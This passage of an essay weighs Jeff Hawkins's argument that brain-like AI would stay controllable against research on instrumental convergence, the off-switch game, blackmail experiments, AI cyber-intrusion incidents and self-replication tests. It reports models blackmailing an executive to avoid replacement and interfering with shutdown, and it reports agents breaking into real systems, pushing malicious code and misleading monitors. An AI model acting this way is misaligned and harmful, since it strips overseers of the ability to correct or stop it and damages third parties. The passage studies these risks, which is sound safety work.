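Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If A's average utility is one unit higher than B's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose A about 84 percent of the time.

More capable models gave answers that fitted the formula better and contained fewer circles, where a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The fitted scale for GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. OpenAI presumably did not intend this preference.

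But the models had to answer A or B even if they had no real preference, so a slight but steady bias in their answers could look like a value. A model that was good at predicting a consistent character would also answer consistently. GPT-4o and the other chat models in the study had received further training, so their preferences may not have come from prediction. The study would be stronger evidence of goals if the same rankings predicted what the models did on real tasks, when no one had asked about their preferences and acting on them meant giving something up.

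### Networks that learn to plan

A network might also develop its own planning method during training, a possibility Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They called a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They thought training was most likely to produce an optimiser when the tasks were too varied for a network to memorise good responses and the training favoured compact solutions. Such a network's objective could differ from the one its designers used to train it.

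In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next answer in a series of simple numerical examples. The networks' internal calculations closely matched gradient descent, a standard method for reducing errors step by step. Networks trained purely to predict had therefore learned to optimise, but only to fit the examples they were given.

Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela, a chess network trained partly to predict the moves chosen by a search program. In selected positions, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 percent accuracy. Leela had therefore learned to look ahead, although the search program whose moves it predicted was already designed to win. This suggests that a predictor can acquire both planning and its goal from the agent it predicts.

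The clearest cases of a learned goal that differs from the intended one come from training with rewards. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. The program learned its goal from rewards, so the case supports Byrnes's worries about inner misalignment but doesn't show that prediction alone produces goals. None of these experiments found a pure predictor with plans of its own for the outside world.

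### Prediction as a source of action

The neuroscientist Karl Friston denies that the brain divides cleanly into a model and a set of drives. In his theory of active inference, the brain reduces the gap between the sensations it predicts and the ones it receives, either by correcting the prediction or by acting. As in Byrnes's example of the arm, predicting a movement causes it, because reflexes move the body until the sensations match the prediction. Hawkins treats prediction mainly as a way to test the brain's model, but in Friston's theory it also moves the body, so an expectation can cause action as a desire does.

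Critics ask why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in 2012 that surprise depends on what the animal expects:

surprise = −ln(probability the animal's model gives to the sensation)

Suppose an animal's model gives a 90 percent chance of being fed on any day. Its surprise is then about 0.1 on a day with food and about 2.3 on a day without. Surprise soon builds up if the animal stays in the dark room without food, so it leaves to look for some.

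This works only if the animal keeps expecting to be fed. An ordinary learner would notice after a few days that the room never contained food, and hunger would stop being surprising. The theory therefore requires some expectations that experience can hardly change, and evolution could have supplied them. Hawkins could fairly reply that a fixed expectation of food amounts to hunger, and that engineers can leave it out.

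Leaving out the old brain would not necessarily produce a machine without goals. If the machine still chose its movements to reduce its prediction errors, it would tend to stay in a dark room, where little unexpected happens, and it might resist anyone who tried to turn on the light. It would be safer if it used errors only to correct its model. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's activity Karl Friston's theory of prediction-error reduction explains, but the theory shows that a designer can create a goal by connecting prediction to movement, without adding anything that looks like a drive.

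### What would carry over to an artificial neocortex

Hawkins has a serious reply to this evidence, which is that language models, whose limits he described to Sima, are not intelligent in the sense he means. Clay and colleagues say their own system works on fundamentally different principles from deep learning, the method behind language models. A language model's prediction is also its output, whereas a cortical column's prediction is separate from the movement it proposes. A machine built from such columns could predict that a burglar will break a window without breaking one itself. We can therefore infer little about such a machine from the results on insecure code and AI stories.

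They would become more relevant if the machine learned by copying people. Hawkins told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would like a machine that could read the internet and talk to him, and copying is an obvious way to learn to talk. On The Jim Rutt Show, Clay marvelled that her one-year-old son could imitate something after watching her do it once, and she did not think neural networks could match that. A machine that learned as her son does would copy actions that people had reasons for, and it might pick up some of the reasons too.

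The mathematics of self-fulfilling forecasts applies more directly to Hawkins's machines, because it depends on what the learning process favours, not on whether the learner is made of columns. These machines would also lack the protection of fixed data. As Clay explained on the same programme, deep networks usually learn from a collection of examples that engineers can shuffle, but a machine that learns by moving generates its own experience, so what it learns now affects what it encounters next. It has no reason to seek out a predictable world if its errors only correct its model, but if it also learns to repeat movements that lead to fewer errors, it is in the same position as the newspaper's program.

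Hawkins says he can rule out unwanted goals because he knows how the system works. That is a good argument about Monty's present code, in which programmers wrote the rule for choosing movements, but a weaker one about the finished machine. He admitted to Fridman that he worries about details of his theory, including whether each column is an independent modelling system. Monty also does little so far to change the outside world, and a tendency to steer events could only show up in a machine that can change it.

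Once Monty can manipulate objects, engineers could test whether it acquires a goal. They could put it in a room without a task and give it two levers, one that makes everything hold still and another that keeps things changing. One version would use its prediction errors only to correct its model, while the other would also use them to learn which movements to repeat. The engineers would swap the levers from time to time to rule out simple habit. If the first version still consistently chose the same kind of room, that would be strong evidence against Hawkins's third premise. If only the second version did, he could keep the premise, but designers would have to watch for goals they add by accident through the rule for learning movements.

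## Would a machine with an assigned goal let itself be stopped?

Even if an artificial neocortex passed a test like this, its owners would then give it work to do. Hawkins thinks goal misalignment depends on "two improbabilities": that the machine would refuse to stop when people told it to, and that it could hold out against them. A machine might refuse because its assigned goal may be easier to reach if nobody can interrupt the work. Its ability to hold out would depend on what machines can do, which has changed a great deal since Hawkins wrote his book.

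### The coffee robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care. Bostrom generalized the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* and called it instrumental convergence. He listed five things that a machine might pursue, without valuing them for their own sake, because they would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

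Russell reduced the argument to a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will order it to stop on the way. It could avoid hearing the order by switching off its microphone, but the lost time would lower its score by 0.02.

expected score if it allows the order = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

expected score if it blocks the order = 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

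A robot that chooses the plan with the highest expected score will switch off its microphone so that it can't hear an order to shut down. It doesn't have to fear being off or dislike the person giving the order. It would do the same to avoid an order to fetch tea, because it scores plans by its current goal, and fetching tea scores nothing.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the robot foresees the order, can block it and searches for the best plan, and that its score depends only on coffee and lost time. Hawkins would object to the last assumption, since he expects designers to build in other concerns. Suppose they subtract 0.10 from the score whenever the robot blocks an order. Blocking is then worth 0.88, so the robot allows the order. But if it expects an even chance of being stopped, allowing the order is worth only 0.50, so it blocks the order. A larger penalty would fix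 that case, but the designers would have to make the penalty large enough for every situation and define "blocking" to cover every way the robot could get the same result.

### LeCun and Russell

Russell and LeCun argued about this robot on Facebook in 2019, after LeCun posted the article he wrote with Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. In Russell's version, the robot has a button that switches off the person who might switch it off. Russell pointed out that pressing this button is part of the best plan, even though the robot has "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

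LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines yet stupid enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He added, correctly, that the robot has no more reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. This is a good reason to prefer short tasks, but it helps less with a robot that looks after an elderly person or prepares Mars for settlers, because that work goes on for years.

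LeCun expected designers to put safeguards into the objective and to keep a way of adding more when something went wrong. Like Hawkins, he compared this to giving a car brakes. Adding safeguards later is difficult because, if the robot's present objective doesn't include the new safeguard, the robot has the same reason to prevent the change as it had to avoid the order for tea. Its designers would need to design it to accept corrections before they knew which ones it needed.

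LeCun cited Facebook as an example of successful correction. It had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a measure of success. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both were partly right, since Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. But its recommendation system was not making plans to stop the engineers, so the correction is weak evidence about a machine that could make such plans.

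If the safeguards failed, LeCun said, people could still attack even a superintelligent machine because it is a physical object. He also said that a second machine designed only to neutralise it would win if the two had similar computing power. He compared these defenders to a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems but not over people. Russell found the proposal terrifying. Bengio, summarising the debate, took Russell to mean that the defenders would be armed and might also have badly chosen objectives.

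Zador doubted that attacking people would ever be the robot's best plan, because they might retaliate. He compared such a plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural answer. An omnipotent robot could protect itself in many other ways, he said, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. His reply is enough to challenge Hawkins's fourth premise, which fails if the machine ignores requests to stop, whether or not it hurts anyone.

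Retaliation does make a difference, however. Suppose people notice 30 percent of the robot's attempts to block an order and always stop the robot when they do. Blocking is then worth 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the robot does better by allowing the order. If people notice only 1 percent of a more capable robot's attempts, blocking is worth 0.97, and that robot will try it even though its goal is the same. Hawkins's two improbabilities are therefore connected, because a machine that gets better at resisting people also has more reason to resist them. For the same reason, a weak machine's obedience is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

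Bengio thought it was reasonable to hope, but not certain, that researchers would learn to give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to risk humanity's existence on the remaining 0.1 percent.

### How many goals favour staying on?

Russell overstated the case when he told Vanity Fair that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. A robot whose only goal is to get the coffee delivered can accept being switched off if another robot will deliver it, and a robot whose goal is to be off by midnight has a reason to let someone switch it off.

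Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more careful claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Roughly, if a machine can reach more outcomes by staying on than by shutting down, staying on is the best choice for most possible goals. Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on lets the machine choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, shutdown comes first a quarter of the time, so staying on is best for three-quarters of goals.

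The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow uses decision theory to work out what a rational machine with random desires would tend to do. Gallow finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later, but finds no similar tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

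Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an outcome. The world can go on in many ways after a machine shuts down, and a machine with random desires might prefer some of them to any future in which it is still running. If shutdown counts as many outcomes instead of one, the three-to-one advantage for staying on disappears.

Gallow's result is a good reply to anyone who infers catastrophe just because a machine has goals. It is less reassuring about the machines people will build, because those machines' goals won't be random. Companies assign goals that take work, and a machine usually has to be running to do it. Gallow also agrees with Bostrom about the tendency to preserve present desires, the tendency most likely to make a machine resist new instructions.

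There is also an argument against that tendency. A robot that lets its owner change its goal from coffee to tea always pursues the goal it has at the time, since coffee stops being its goal when the change is made. This may be a good point about what rationality requires, but it would not change how Russell's robot behaves. That robot scores a plan by whether the coffee arrives, so it would still give the tea plan a zero.

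### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to build a robot that is unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell worked out how this could help. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but does not know how much the person would value a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

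Suppose the robot is tidying an office and finds a pile of old papers. The probability that they are rubbish is 0.6. Throwing them out is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −20 if the person needs them.

act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best to wait because the person knows whether the papers matter and will use the off switch only if they do. The robot gains from leaving the switch alone, since the person's attempt to use it is evidence that the action would be a mistake.

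This is probably the best theoretical support for Hawkins's fourth premise. Unlike Hawkins, who would stop out of concern for other people, the robot in the game has a reason to stop that does not depend on affection, shame or any other product of the old brain. But its programmers have to give it the goal of doing what the person values, and Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to do that for a machine that learns like a brain.

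The result also depends on the person being well informed and the robot being unsure. A few mistakes do little harm, since waiting is still worth 4.6 if the person makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time. But if the robot has learned enough to be 99 percent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting at once is worth 9.7, while waiting for the same person is worth about 8.9, so the robot throws the papers out.

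That is fine if the robot's confidence is justified. Ryan Carey pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programming error could make such a robot confident and wrong, and it might ignore the off switch when people most needed it. In the game, the robot also can't influence the person's decision. A real robot might be able to describe the papers misleadingly, or wait until their owner was out of the room.

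### Blackmail by email

Hawkins gave a machine in charge of nuclear weapons as his example of one that might use blackmail to prevent people from stopping it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues described experiments in which language models could attempt blackmail with only an email account and a secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the work in June 2025.

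Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, each model managed email for a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American industry. It learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive would replace the model with a different one at five that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it threatened to expose him.

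Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 percent of the time. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In adapted versions of the scenario, it was 12 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 1 percent for its o4-mini.

When Lynch and colleagues removed both the change of direction and the planned replacement, the models almost never blackmailed anyone. In another variation, the new model would pursue the same goal as the old one. The coffee robot would have no reason to resist such a replacement, but many of the models still blackmailed someone. Instrumental convergence does not explain this well. A better explanation may be that models that have learned from human writing tend to act as a threatened character would.

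When Lynch and colleagues told the models not to jeopardise human safety and not to use personal affairs as leverage, the models blackmailed the executive less often, but some still did.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that it placed the important facts close together and left the models few other ways to protect their goal, and said they knew of no similar case in real use. A model might also have treated the affair as a clue in a story. To check for this, they had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those where it said it was in a test. If those statements are reliable, the artificial setting made the model behave better.

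Later models have done much better on these scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported hardly any blackmail. However, the model often recognised when it was being tested, and some bad behaviour returned when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition. Researchers at Palisade Research and elsewhere have also found that some models interfere with shutdown procedures so they can finish a task, occasionally even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

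These experiments can't show how often a machine would resist in ordinary use, but they undermine Hawkins's assumption that a machine would need something like control of nuclear weapons to blackmail people. A machine needs leverage only over whoever is about to switch it off, so the precautions he relied on, such as requiring more than one person to launch a missile, would not have protected the executive.

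### Attacks on real systems

LeCun told Russell in 2019 that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new ways to reach an objective in the real world. By 2026 such machines existed, and some had caused damage. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

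All four incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. The model had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a simulated network, and according to Anthropic's first account of the incidents, the challenge did not require any particular method. The model was told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

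Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic then restarted the model from points partway through the run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

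The other models were less persistent. An internal research model ended its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 was much less likely to go ahead.

Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models pursuing their task recklessly and favouring reasoning that let them continue. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned one. Nothing in this account resembles an urge to dominate or a fear of death. The models did harm by continuing a task when they should have stopped, which did not require an old brain or an imitation of one.

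An engineered drive may still have contributed. Anthropic trains its models partly with rewards, which could have taught them to persist almost regardless of the consequences. It searched for the origin of the biased reasoning but could not find a single cause. The bias appeared during training with rewards but did not become more common as training went on.

Hawkins could correctly reply that people were responsible at every step, since they asked for a break-in, removed the usual safeguards and left the internet connected. The incidents also don't directly test whether a machine would accept a later request to stop, because nobody made one. In some cases the models tried to abandon the task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding no way to abort.

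The incidents are better evidence about whether designers can be relied on to provide safeguards that work. Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. When it tried its newer live monitors on the transcripts, they reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Hawkins's example of automatic brakes leaves out this kind of failure, in which the machine's own output misleads the safeguard.

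The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported a separate incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar challenge. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used false identities to pressure a developer into approving harmful code. Anthropic's finding that the models concealed nothing in the other four incidents therefore does not guarantee that they will deal honestly with people.

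Some newer models behave better, but they still often choose harmful actions. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this improvement comes from better training or from the newer models being better at recognising a test. But in September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

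### Could people still stop it?

To win a war, a machine might need the worldwide control that Hawkins described. But a program could make itself hard to stop with far less if it could break into other people's computers and keep copies of itself running there.

AISI uses simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how well models can break in. In the spring of 2026, the ranges were small and undefended, and models were given a foothold at the start. A version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI then built harder ranges. It reported that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

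The Zero Energy network had stronger security than the earlier ones. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network that had no deliberately planted way in and whose design had been through a security review. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

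Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The results do not establish that either model could break into a well-defended company, let alone stay in its network after the staff noticed. But they weaken Pinker's picture of a disobedient machine as a helpless brain in a vat, at least when the machine has a network connection.

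A machine would also have to copy itself to survive on other computers. *RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black and colleagues at AISI, breaks this into smaller tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's own files, and keeping the copies running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest version of each group, it reached that level in 9 of the 20. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last, and Black and colleagues concluded that current models were not yet a credible threat.

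AISI reported later that year that two leading models had succeeded on more than 60 percent of its self-replication tests. It thought they were still unlikely to replicate under real conditions, and it had not seen any model try to do so spontaneously. Hawkins advised people never to create a self-replicating system, but no one designed these models to replicate. They acquired many of the necessary skills by becoming good at programming and running servers, so his advice would be hard to follow without giving up useful machines.

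METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 to assess how far such abilities would take a model inside an AI company. According to the summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which they operate without permission, but could not make them highly robust. This supports Hawkins's fifth premise for the models of that time.

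Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued more broadly that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because they probably lacked strong hidden abilities and because severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

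Hawkins relies mainly on designers making machines willing to stop, whereas METR's reviewers rely mainly on the machines' inability to do much harm. If the machine were the coffee robot, they would be more confident that people would catch it trying to block an order to stop than that it would never try. This protection weakens as machines improve, and Anthropic's report lists a possible sudden change in capabilities among its limitations.

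The models in that report dated from July 2026. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems that automate research had been low at that point. METR also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.
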